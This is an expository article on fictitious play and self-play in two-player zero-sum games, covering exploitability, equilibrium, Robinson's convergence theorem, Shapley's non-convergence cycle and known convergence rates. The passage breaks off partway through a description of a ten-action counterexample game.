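# Fictitious play and self-play as ways of generating adversarial strategies

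## Games, best responses and exploitability

In self-play, a game-playing program trains by playing against copies of itself, or against other programs that are learning at the same time, and adjusting its play to the results. Programs that learned this way have matched or beaten top human players at backgammon, chess and Go. Fictitious play is an older, related idea from game theory, proposed by George Brown in 1951, in which each player responds as well as possible to the opponent's past behaviour. Both methods produce strategies by trying to beat particular opponents. Those strategies may not do well against other opponents, and the theory of two-player zero-sum games provides the tools for judging whether they do.

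### Zero-sum games and equilibrium

A two-player game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the other loses. A single table, the payoff matrix A, then describes the whole game. The row player picks a row, the column player picks a column without seeing that choice, and the entry where they meet is the row player's payoff. The column player gets the same number with the sign reversed. Rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, looks like this:

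| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A pure strategy is a single row or column. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over rows or columns, from which the player draws one before the game. If p is the row player's distribution and q is the column player's, the row player's expected payoff is pᵀAq. Chess and poker fit the same scheme in principle, but each row or column is a complete plan for every situation the player could meet, and the table is too large to write down. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, such a plan is usually called a policy.

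A best response to q is any strategy with the highest possible average payoff against q. The vector Aq lists each row's average payoff against q, so a row with the largest entry is a best response, and there is always a pure one. For example, paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies, each of which is a best response to the other. If the row player has to announce p before the column player responds, the cautious choice is the p with the best worst case. The column player can do the same calculation for their own strategy, and in 1928 John von Neumann proved that the two calculations give the same number, the minimax value of the game. The two cautious choices together form a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, and at equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time.

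A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but they all give the same payoffs, and pairing one player's strategy from any equilibrium with the other player's strategy from any other also gives an equilibrium. A player can therefore play an equilibrium strategy without guessing which equilibrium the opponent has chosen.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

The standard measure of how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium is the duality gap, which Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, write as

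Gap(p, q) = maxᵢ (Aq)ᵢ − minⱼ (Aᵀp)ⱼ

The maximum is the most the row player could earn against q. The minimum is the lowest payoff the column player could hold p to. The actual payoff pᵀAq lies between them, so the gap is the sum of what the row player would gain by switching to a best response and what the column player would gain by doing the same. Neither gain can be negative, and the gap is zero exactly when p and q form an equilibrium. Machine-learning papers often call the gap NashConv. Calculating it does not require the value of the game, which is useful because finding that value is in general as hard as finding an optimal strategy, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) note in *Approximate Exploitability*.

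Exploitability is half the duality gap. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) interpret it as the average winnings of a worst-case opponent who plays half the games from each seat.

If both players always play rock, Aq is the first column of the table, (0, 1, −1), whose largest entry is 1, and Aᵀp is the first row, (0, −1, 1), whose smallest entry is −1. The gap is 1 − (−1) = 2 and the exploitability is 1, the worst possible in this game, because a best response wins every time. If both play the uniform mixture, every entry of both vectors is 0, so the gap and the exploitability are also 0. If both lean towards rock, with probabilities ½, ¼ and ¼, the best response, paper, averages ¼ a game, so the gap is ½ and the exploitability is ¼.

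If an agent with zero exploitability plays both seats equally often, no opponent can do better than tie with it on average. But the agent isn't guaranteed to win, even against a weak opponent. *DeepStack* (2017), the paper on a poker program of that name, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where an exact equilibrium player only ties with someone who almost always plays rock. Low exploitability is more useful in complicated games, because opponents make mistakes of their own, and Rudolph and colleagues observe that even agents with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in practice.

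An exact best response is hard to compute because it normally requires a pass through the entire game. In *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) estimated that such a pass would take ten years at three billion states a second for two-player limit Texas hold'em, a poker game with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. They made the calculation feasible by reorganising it. No similar solution is available for no-limit hold'em, which has around 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, or for Go, which has around 10¹⁷⁰.

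For large games, researchers settle for a lower bound on exploitability. They freeze the agent, which turns the game into a single-player problem, and search for an opponent that beats it. A perfect opponent would win at least as much as the one they find. The bound can be loose, though. Timbers and colleagues trained opponents by reinforcement learning and compared them with local best response, an older poker method that looks one action ahead and uses a rule of thumb for the rest of the hand. They tested both in two-player hold'em with a reduced set of bets, against strategies simple enough that their exact exploitability was known. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent won 69% of the available winnings and local best response won 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the trained opponent won 99% and local best response 65%. Each method missed about a third of the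 available winnings against one of these simple strategies, so a failed search for weaknesses is only modest evidence that an agent has none.

### Average strategy and last iterate

After many rounds of learning, "the strategy the learner found" can mean either the last iterate or the average strategy. The last iterate is the strategy the learner plays now. The average strategy is a mixture of all the strategies it has played so far. To play the average strategy, the learner picks one past round at random before each game and uses that round's strategy for the whole game.

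The last iterate and the average strategy can differ in exploitability as much as the game allows. If a learner cycles through rock, paper and scissors, its last iterate has exploitability 1 in every round. Its average strategy is uniform after every third round, and the average's deviations from uniform between those rounds shrink over time. A theorem about the average therefore doesn't protect someone who deploys the last iterate. This matters in practice because, as Rudolph and colleagues note, fictitious play and several of its descendants have guarantees only for an average, while the network available when training stops is a last iterate.

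### Three meanings of "robust"

People who call a game-playing agent robust may mean that it has low exploitability, a good record against a fixed set of opponents, or a high rating. These meanings are easy to confuse, and evidence from poker indicates that confusing them is dangerous.

The three best no-limit programs at the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, ran local best response against two of the three and against several earlier entrants. A player who folds every hand loses 0.75 big blinds per hand. Every competition program they tested was more exploitable than that, typically by several big blinds per hand. Head-to-head results also did not show which programs were more exploitable.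 According to *DeepStack*, Act1 and Slumbot were statistically level when they played each other, but local best response put Act1's exploitability 1.3 big blinds per hand lower than Slumbot's.

A strategy's results against one opponent can understate how exploitable it is. Timbers and colleagues used A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train an agent at Leduc poker, a toy version of the game. The agent lost 0.72 a game to a near-equilibrium player, but its exploitability was 2.39, slightly higher than that of random play. Johanson and colleagues measured more than three dozen limit hold'em strategies and found that better worst-case performance did not always bring better tournament results.

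A rating reduces a player's record to one number, which loses information. The Elo system, familiar from chess, gives each player a rating r and predicts that player 1 beats player 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), in the scaling of *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019). *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) stresses that this formula assumes skill is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. If rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings, the formula predicts an even chance in a match between any two of them, although the outcome is certain.

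The rating also depends on who else is in the pool. If a second copy of rock is added to a round-robin of rock, paper and scissors, paper rises to the top of the table, although the game has not changed. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes this sensitivity to clones in general terms, and *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that when the game is not transitive, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets.

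Exploitability is not the only useful measure of an agent. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both. In games that end in a plain win or loss, the measure saturates quickly. They suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to find, for instance by how much training it takes. That seems sensible for Go and chess, where nearly every agent is probably beatable by someone.

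### Why a fixed set of opponents is not enough

The obvious way to build a strong agent is to collect good opponents and train against them. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, showed what can go wrong. They took seven programs for limit hold'em and built a counter-strategy to each. For each target they typically watched five million hands, counted how often it took each action in each kind of situation, and computed a best response to those frequencies in a simplified version of the game. Then they played every counter-strategy against all seven targets and against CFR5, a program close to equilibrium. Part of the result, in thousandths of a small bet won per hand:

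| | vs PsOpti4 | vs A60 | vs S1239 | Average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response to PsOpti4** | 137 | −227 | −106 | −129 |
| **Response to A60** | −442 | 2170 | −359 | −142 |
| **Response to S1239** | −20 | −89 | 106 | 3 |
| **CFR5** | 36 | 93 | 70 | 56 |

Each counter-strategy beat the opponent it was built for, sometimes by a huge margin, and lost to most of the others. A60, a failed experiment exploitable for more than 2,000, still beat every counter-strategy except the one built for it. CFR5 lost to no opponent and had the best average, but it won only 93 against A60, while the counter-strategy built for A60 won 2,170.

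Training against a larger collection of opponents helps only to a point, because a best response to any fixed mixture of them is tuned to that mixture, and the strategies outside the collection always vastly outnumber those inside. Fixing the opponent at equilibrium also fails. It requires knowing the equilibrium in advance, and it can leave the learner with no reason to prefer one strategy over another. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, every strategy earns exactly 0 against the uniform mixture, including "always rock". Rudolph and colleagues remark that, in general, there may be no fixed distribution of opponents that is sufficient. The opponents have to change as the learner changes, so something must keep generating them.

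### Early self-play programs

Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s already did this. It played as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its scoring of board positions after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring. If Alpha failed too often, usually three times, the program made a drastic and arbitrary change to Alpha's scoring to get it out of whatever trap it was in.

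Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon, written at IBM around 1990, used one neural network to choose the moves for both sides. The network started from random weights and learned to predict the outcome of its own games. With only the raw board as input, it reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games. A later version, with hand-made features and a short look-ahead, lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, as Tesauro (1995) reports in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*.

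Tesauro had not been confident that self-play would work. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992), he warned that the best strategy for one side depends on what the other side does, so a network that adapts to its own play may get stuck in strategies that are consistent with each other but bad. He later gave the dice part of the credit for the success, because they lead to positions the players would not have chosen. Without such noise, he wrote, a program might explore only a narrow part of the game and settle on "some horrible strategy" that looks fine against itself. Researchers had already seen such failures in checkers and Go.

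Samuel's learner trained against its most recent champion, Tesauro's trained against its current self, and each player in Brown's fictitious play responds to the opponent's entire history of play. The choice of opponents matters, and self-play's success in backgammon does not show that the choice matters little elsewhere. Which opponents should a learner train against, and what does that choice guarantee?

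## Fictitious play: the rule, and where it converges or cycles

Fictitious play weights all of the opponent's past rounds equally. Brown (1949) proposed it in *Some Notes on Computation of Games Solutions*, a report for the RAND Corporation, as a way to calculate a game's solution. Ozdaglar, Sayin and Zhang (2021) explain in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* that the play is "fictitious" because one person can carry it out alone by thinking through both sides.

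### Brown's rule

Each player keeps a tally of the opponent's past actions. In every round, each player plays a best response to the frequencies in their tally, then adds the opponent's new action to it. In the first round, when the tallies are empty, the players can choose any action.

In symbols, let p and q be the two players' frequencies after t rounds. If row i is a best response to q and column j is a best response to p, the frequencies after the next round are

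p′ = (1 − η)p + ηeᵢ and q′ = (1 − η)q + ηeⱼ, with η = 1/(t + 1)

where eᵢ is the pure strategy that always plays i. Each average moves a fraction 1/(t + 1) of the way towards the newest action, so the steps get smaller as the history gets longer. The players only need the counts, not the order in which the actions came. If several actions are equally good, a tie-breaking rule picks one.

A player who follows this rule acts as if the opponent were drawing from one fixed mixed strategy. This assumption is false whenever the opponent is learning too, and much of the theory is about how much that matters.

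In Brown's version, the players took turns, so one of them could respond to the other's newest action. Berger (2007), in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play*, traces how later authors gradually replaced this with simultaneous moves, which are now standard. This seemingly small difference affects what people can prove.

### Rock, paper, scissors

Suppose both players use the rule and break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors. The game is symmetric, so they always choose the same action and have the same counts. An action's score is the total it would have earned against everything the opponent has played so far, and each player next chooses the action with the highest score.

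| Round | Action | Counts afterwards (R, P, S) | Scores afterwards (R, P, S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Paper | 1, 3, 0 | −3, 1, 2 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 3, 1 | −2, 0, 2 |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 3, 2 | −1, −1, 2 |
| 7 | Scissors | 1, 3, 3 | 0, −2, 2 |
| 8 | Scissors | 1, 3, 4 | 1, −3, 2 |
| 9 | Scissors | 1, 3, 5 | 2, −4, 2 |
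| 10 | Rock | 2, 3, 5 | 2, −3, 1 |

The players choose rock once, paper three times, scissors five times and then rock seven times, with each run two rounds longer than the last. During a run of rock, rock's score doesn't change, because rock ties with itself, while paper gains a point each round and scissors loses one. The run ends when paper overtakes rock, which takes longer each time because paper starts further behind.

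*Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact pattern. After t = 9k² rounds, where k is any positive whole number, each player has chosen rock 3k² − 2k times, paper 3k² times and scissors 3k² + 2k times, and the moves' scores are 2k, −4k and 2k, in that order. A best response to the opponent's average play therefore earns 2k/t a game. Both players could gain that much, so the duality gap is 4k/(9k²) = 4/(9k) = 4/(3√t).

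For k = 10, the counts after 900 rounds are 280, 300 and 320. The gap is about 0.044 and the exploitability about 0.022, so the average is close to equilibrium.

The players' current action never becomes less exploitable. In round 901, rock and scissors are tied, and the players choose rock for the next 61 rounds, starting with that one. An opponent who knew this would play paper and win all 61. The average stabilizes only because each successive run makes up a smaller share of the history. Those 61 rounds are about 6% of the first 961.

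### Why the averages converge in zero-sum games

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved Brown's conjecture that the duality gap of the averages goes to zero in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The result holds however the players start or break ties, and whether they move simultaneously or in turn. Robinson remarked that taking turns seemed to converge faster in numerical examples.

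The easiest way to see why is to imagine that the players adjust continuously and not round by round. Brown had sketched an argument of this kind, and Christopher Harris published a formal proof in 1998, according to *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games*, a note that offers a simpler one. The core of the matter is a few lines of algebra, which Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) write out in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*. Suppose that i and j are still best responses after the players have updated their averages. Then the most the row player could earn has changed from (Aq)ᵢ to

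(1 − η)(Aq)ᵢ + ηAᵢⱼ

and the lowest payoff the column player could hold the row player to has changed from (Aᵀp)ⱼ to

(1 − η)(Aᵀp)ⱼ + ηAᵢⱼ.

The gap is the difference between these two quantities. The term ηAᵢⱼ appears in both and cancels, so the new gap is exactly (1 − η) times the old one.

With η = 1/(t + 1), this means that t times the gap stays constant as long as neither player switches. In continuous time, a switch doesn't make the gap jump, because a player changes action exactly when two actions tie. The gap therefore keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/t. Ozdaglar and colleagues call the gap a Lyapunov function for this process, meaning a quantity that falls along every path until it reaches zero.

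Players who move in discrete rounds overshoot. In rock-paper-scissors they switch to paper only after paper has already overtaken rock, and t times the gap goes up by as much as 2 at each switch. That product is 2 after the first round and 40 after the 900th. The overshooting matters less and less, because 40 is small compared with 900 and the steps keep getting smaller. Ordinary fictitious play therefore also converges, by general theorems on approximating continuous processes with discrete ones that Ozdaglar and colleagues cite, but not at the 1/t speed.

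Robinson's own proof handles discrete rounds directly, by induction on the size of the payoff matrix. It divides the history into long windows of equal length and tracks how t times the gap changes from one window to the next.

- In some windows, every row and every column is a best response at some point. A score can change by at most a per round, where a is the largest payoff in absolute terms. An action that recently had the best score can't have fallen far behind, so all the scores are still close together when the window ends, and t times the gap is at most 4a times the window's length.
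- In the remaining windows, at least one action is never a best response, so nobody plays it. The players are in effect playing a smaller game. By the induction hypothesis the theorem already holds there, so t times the gap grows by only a tiny fraction of the window's length.

Robinson started from the latest window in which every action was played and added up the small increases since then. She concluded that t times the gap grows more slowly than t, so the gap goes to zero.

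Under the theorem, the averages approach the set of equilibria but may not settle on one of them. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) gives a small example. The row player has two actions and the column player three, with payoffs (1, 0, ¼) in the first row and (0, 1, ¼) in the second. Any mixture that puts between ¼ and ¾ on the first row is an equilibrium strategy for the row player. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds with random tie-breaking, the frequency of the first row kept moving back and forth between ¼ and ¾. Moon also proves that in some zero-sum games no tie-breaking rule can make the averages settle. Exploitability is zero everywhere in the equilibrium set, so this doesn't matter to someone who only wants low exploitability, but it would matter to someone who reads the learned frequencies as the only solution.

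### Other games in which the averages converge

Outside zero-sum games each player has a separate payoff table, A for the row player and B for the column player, and the terms that cancelled above no longer have to cancel. Even so, the averages converge in several other classes of game:

- **Games with identical interests**, in which all players receive the same payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved this in 1996 for any number of players.
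- **Weighted potential games**, in which a single function F tracks everyone's incentives: when one player changes action, the change in that player's payoff is a fixed positive multiple of the change in F. Traffic games in which drivers share congested roads are of this type. Monderer and Shapley proved this too.
- **Two-by-n games**, in which one player has just two actions. Berger (2003), in *Fictitious Play in 2×n Games*, proved it for continuous time, excluding degenerate games (those in which a player gets the same payoff from two different actions against the same opposing action).
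- **Networks of two-player games** in which the payoffs of all players together sum to zero. Ewerhart and Valkanova (2016), in *Fictitious Play in Networks*, proved this in continuous time.

Berger's proof for two-by-n games maps the state of play onto a rectangle. The horizontal position is the frequency of the row player's first action, and the vertical position is that action's current advantage over the second. The path of play moves right when the advantage is positive and left when it is negative, and it cannot cross itself. A path that failed to converge would have to spiral towards a closed loop, and a comparison of similar triangles shows that no such loop can exist.

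The convergence argument is simpler for potential games, at least if the players take turns as Brown intended. A player switches only to an action that does better against the opponent's current action, so every switch increases the potential F. Since F can never return to an earlier value, the players can't cycle forever and end up at a pure equilibrium. Berger used this argument for the broader class of ordinal potential games, where F only has to move in the same direction as the payoff. The argument fails with simultaneous moves because both players may switch at once, each responding to an action the other has just stopped playing.

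In a coordination game, the players' average choices can converge to an equilibrium even though the players never coordinate. Suppose two players earn 1 each if they choose the same side of the road and 0 if they don't. They start on different sides, so in round 2 each switches to the side the other was on, and they earn 0 again. Now the counts are even. If one player breaks ties towards the left and the other towards the right, the pattern repeats for ever. Both averages converge to half left and half right, which is an equilibrium worth ½ a round to each player. But the players earn nothing because they never choose the same side in the same round, which the averages don't show. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, constructed coordination games in which even the averages fail to converge. They found that players who gradually forget the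 past and occasionally act at random do learn to coordinate in the long run.

The zero-sum result does not extend to three players in general. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a "bank" that has only one action and whose payoff offsets the other two players' combined payoff. The bank doesn't affect how the other two learn, so a two-player game in which fictitious play fails to converge gives a three-player zero-sum game in which it also fails to converge.

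### Shapley's cycle

Lloyd Shapley published the first two-player game of that kind in 1964. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row 2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player's number. The column player wants to be one lower than the row player, with 3 counting as one lower than 1. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each number a third of the time and earn an average of ⅓ a round.

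Suppose both players start with action 1. The column player does better with column 3 against row 1, so eventually switches to it. The row player then switches to row 3, the column player switches to column 2, and play continues through six cells: (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1), and back to (1,1).

If both players break ties in favour of the lower number, the first ten runs last 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and 59 rounds. Eventually each run is about 1.466 times as long as the one before (the exact ratio solves θ³ − θ² = 1), so the runs get roughly ten times longer with every trip around the cycle. The newest run therefore always makes up about a third of the history, which is enough to keep the averages moving. In the limiting cycle that Shapley calculated, the frequency of each action keeps swinging between about 13% and 59% instead of settling near a third. In rock-paper-scissors,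 by contrast, the runs lengthen by a constant amount rather than a constant factor, so each becomes a negligible part of the history.

The algebra from the zero-sum case explains why. Let W be the most the row player could earn against q plus the most the column player could earn against p. In a zero-sum game W is just the duality gap. As long as neither player switches, the update turns W into

(1 − η)W + η(Aᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ).

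When the game is zero-sum, the last bracket is 0, so W approaches 0. In each of the six cells of Shapley's cycle, one player gets 1 and the other gets 0, so the bracket is always 1 and W approaches 1. At the equilibrium W would be ⅔, so the averages can't be approaching the equilibrium. The players are better off cycling, since their payoffs total 1 each round and would total only ⅔ at equilibrium.

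Shapley suspected that a counterexample to convergence needs "elements of both coordination and competition". *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) supports this by splitting the game into an identical-interest part and a zero-sum part. Fictitious play converges in games of either type, but may not converge in a mixture of the two.

Shapley's proof covers a whole class of payoff tables with the same ordering of payoffs, works for any tie-breaking rule and can be adapted to players who take turns. Whether play cycles does depend somewhat on the starting point. In experiments, *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) reproduced the growing runs from Shapley's start and found that some random mixed starts lead to the equilibrium. Still, *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) describes the equilibrium as unstable, with nearby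 paths spiralling outwards to the six-cell cycle. The same thing happens in a game that James Jordan built for three players with two actions each. *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games* (2007) examines three-by-three games in which regular cycles give way to chaos as the payoffs change.

### Following the leader

In online learning, a learner has to make a decision each round before seeing the outcome. Abernethy and colleagues point out that fictitious play is known in this field as "follow the leader", because the learner chooses whichever action would have done best so far. The usual test of such a rule is regret, the total that the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual play, minus what the learner earned. A good rule keeps regret per round close to zero in the long run against *any* opponent.

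Follow the leader fails this test in matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and the learner wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The learner therefore shows whichever side the opponent has shown more often, or heads if the counts are even. An opponent who knows this rule can show the other side every time, so both players alternate, with the learner starting on heads and the opponent on tails. After 900 rounds, the learner has lost every one. Always showing heads would have broken even, so the learner's regret is 900, the highest possible against an opponent who shows each side equally often.

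The learner lost every round of this match, but its average strategy is half heads and half tails, which is the equilibrium and so has zero exploitability.

Regret also explains how this is compatible with Robinson's theorem. In a zero-sum game, the two players' actual earnings cancel when their regrets are added, so the sum of the regrets divided by the number of rounds is exactly the duality gap of their average strategies. In the rock-paper-scissors trace, every round was a tie and the best single action would have earned 20 over 900 rounds, so each player's regret was 20 and the gap was 40/900. In the matching-pennies match, the learner's regret was 900 and the opponent's was −900, so the gap was zero. A small gap limits only the sum of the regrets, so one player can still have done terribly. Robinson's theorem guarantees a small gap when both players use fictitious play, but it doesn't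 limit a player's regret against an opponent who does something else.

### Smoothed fictitious play

The obvious repair is to make the learner less predictable. In smoothed, or stochastic, fictitious play, the learner keeps the same tally but chooses at random, with better actions more likely. A common version gives row i a probability proportional to

exp((Aq)ᵢ/τ)

where τ, the temperature, controls the amount of randomness. When τ is close to zero the learner almost always plays the best response, and when τ is large it plays almost uniformly. Online learning has two close relatives of this rule. "Follow the regularised leader" adds a penalty for committing too strongly to one action, and "follow the perturbed leader" adds random noise to the scores before picking the highest.

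Smoothing greatly limits how much an opponent who knows the rule can exploit the learner. In matching pennies, such an opponent can still calculate the learner's probabilities but can't predict the draw. If the opponent keeps the counts nearly even, as in the match above, those probabilities stay close to a half and the learner loses very little. A learner that lowers the temperature roughly in proportion to 1/√t can drive its regret per round to zero against every opponent.

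Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm proved in 2002 that smoothed fictitious play converges in zero-sum games. *Convergence of Heterogeneous Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2023) describes the limit for a fixed temperature as a quantal response equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each player makes this same kind of noisy response to the other. The learner's current action probabilities change smoothly with the averages, so they converge too. Plain fictitious play doesn't guarantee this, because its current action can jump from rock to paper however steady the averages are.

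Smoothing introduces a bias. At the limit, a player with n actions loses at most τ ln n per game compared with a best response, or about 0.11 for three actions and τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature reduces the bias but makes the learner's behaviour more abrupt. In games like Shapley's, smoothed learners with a low temperature can still cycle.

### What happens if the live learner is deployed

Suppose someone trains a rock-paper-scissors player by plain fictitious play for 900 rounds and then has to choose what to release. The counts are 280, 300 and 320, and the opponent knows everything about the player except the outcomes of random draws.

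| What plays | Opponent's winnings per game |
|---|---|
| The average strategy | 0.022 |
| The current action, frozen | 1 |
| The live learner, still updating | 1 |
| The same counts, smoothed with τ = 0.1 | 0.19 |

The frozen player always plays rock and loses to paper. Letting it keep learning doesn't help, because the opponent can run the same calculation one step ahead and win every game. The player starts with rock and loses to paper, which puts scissors ahead in its scores. It then plays scissors twice and loses to rock both times, which ties rock and scissors again, so it goes back to rock. The smoothed player, which plays rock and scissors about 40% of the time each and paper 20%, is much harder to beat. The average is better still, by a factor of about nine in this case.

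Against weak opponents, the live learner can instead do better than the average strategy. If the opponent always plays rock, the average strategy loses 0.022 a game indefinitely. The live learner ties 61 games while its old tally still favours rock, then switches to paper and wins every game after that. When an opponent's strategy settles down, the learner ends up doing as well as a best response, which Ozdaglar and colleagues list among the attractions of fictitious play.

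The live learner is a reasonable choice against opponents who don't adapt, but it is a bad choice against anyone who can study it, and then the average is the better one to deploy. In a three-action game that is easy, because the tally is the average. A program that learns a new neural network each round would have to store every network or train another one to imitate the mixture of them.

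## How fast fictitious play converges

Robinson's theorem guarantees that the averages approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game, but it gives no bound on how long this takes. In rock-paper-scissors, the duality gap shrinks as 4/(3√t), so reaching 0.01 takes about 18,000 rounds. The convergence rate for zero-sum games in general remained an open question for most of the 75 years after Robinson's theorem.

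Most answers take the form "the gap shrinks like t^(−1/k)", up to a constant that depends on the game. If we ignore the constant, the number of rounds needed is:

| Rate | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.01 | Gap of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| t^(−1/2) | 100 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| t^(−1/3) | 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| t^(−1/4) | 10,000 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

### Robinson's bound and Karlin's conjecture

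Robinson gave no rate, but *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (Daskalakis and Pan, 2014) explains that her proof implies one. In a game with m rows and n columns, the gap after t rounds is at most of order t^(−1/(m+n−2)). Her induction removes one row or column at a time, and the bound gets weaker with each removal. The bound is of order t^(−1/4) for a three-by-three game and t^(−1/18) for a ten-by-ten game. At the latter rate, reaching a gap of 0.01 would take 10³⁶ rounds. This is only an upper bound, and actual play may converge far faster.

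In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/2), whatever the size of the game. The conjecture was credible because follow the perturbed leader, a close relative of fictitious play, achieves that rate, and the continuous-time version of fictitious play achieves 1/t. Simulations also seemed to support it. But for decades nobody could prove a better rate than Robinson's for games larger than two by two.

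### Slowing play down with ties

Daskalakis and Pan refuted Karlin's conjecture with a simple game. Each player chooses one of n actions, and the row player earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't, so the payoff matrix is the identity matrix. Under fictitious play, the row player picks the column player's most frequent action so far, and the column player picks the row player's least frequent one. Ties are common, and under the conjecture the players could break them differently each time.

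Let G be t times the gap. In this game, G equals the column player's highest count minus the row player's lowest count. With three actions, the slow sequence repeats a cycle that starts when the row player has used all three actions equally often and the column player has used action 3 the most.

1. The row player keeps choosing action 3. The column player chooses between actions 1 and 2, which are tied, until all three of the column player's counts are level. This takes 3G rounds and leaves G unchanged.
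2. Both players now use only actions 1 and 2, and they follow a slow sequence for the two-action game until the row player's counts are level again. This takes another 6G rounds and raises G by an amount of order √G.

So G grows by about √G every 9G rounds, which makes G proportional to t^(2/3) and the gap, G/t, proportional to t^(−1/3). Nesting the three-action sequence inside a four-action one in the same way, and so on, gives t^(−1/n) for n actions.

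The construction needs someone to break ties so as to delay convergence, which would be unnatural for two players trying to win. Daskalakis and Pan therefore called the version they had refuted Karlin's strong conjecture. They left open a weak version, in which the players break ties at random or by a fixed order of preference. When they simulated random tie-breaking on their own slow examples, the gap seemed to shrink at the rate Karlin conjectured.

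### Games where Karlin's rate holds

*Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono, 2019) proves that fictitious play converges at the t^(−1/2) rate when ties are broken by a fixed order of preference, in every game where matching on an action gives a positive payoff, possibly different for each action, and not matching gives zero. The identity matrix is one such game, and the paper also shows that play on it converges no faster than this.

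Their proof is mostly counting. With fixed preferences, play alternates between stretches where the players choose the same action and stretches where they choose different ones. G can rise only when a player switches actions, and only by a limited amount. The number of rounds in each pair of stretches is at least proportional to how much G has grown so far. If G rises by a constant with every pair, then after s pairs G is proportional to s and the number of rounds, t, is proportional to s², so G grows like √t.

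*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar count for generalised rock-paper-scissors, in which three or more actions form a ring. Each action beats one neighbour, loses to the other and ties with everything else, and the stakes can differ from pair to pair. The players eventually move round the ring in a fixed order, with runs that lengthen in proportion to G. If both players start with the same strategy and use the same tie-breaking rule, Karlin's rate holds whatever that rule is.

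The way ties are broken can also speed up convergence. Lazarsfeld and colleagues found that when all the stakes are equal, one particular fixed tie-breaking rule gives a rate of 1/t. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, if both players start with rock and settle every tie by switching to the action that beats their current one, they never play the same action more than three rounds in a row, and no action's score ever exceeds 1. The gap after 900 rounds is about 0.002, compared with 0.044 when ties are broken in the order rock, paper, scissors.

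### Wang's ten-action game

Wang disproved the weak conjecture in 2025 with a ten-by-ten game that has no ties after the first move. Nine of the actions form three blocks, each an ordinary game of rock-paper-scissors. The blocks are also in a rock-paper-scissors relation, in which every action in block 2 beats every action in block 1, block 3 beats block 2 in the same way, and block 1 beats block 3. A win between blocks is worth at most 1/12 of a win inside a block.

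As in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the gap is twice the best action's score divided by t. Play follows two nested loops:

1. In the inner loop, both players stay in block 1 and cycle through its rock, paper and scissors in lengthening runs. Meanwhile the scores in block 2 rise every round and those in block 3 fall.
2. When the best score in block 2 overtakes the best in block 1, both players move to block 2. Later they move to block 3 and then back to block 1. This is the outer loop.
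3. While the players are away from block 1, the small payoffs between blocks shift its three scores by slightly different amounts. By the time the players return, the differences between those scores have gone back to what they were at an earlier stage of the inner game, so the runs are short again.

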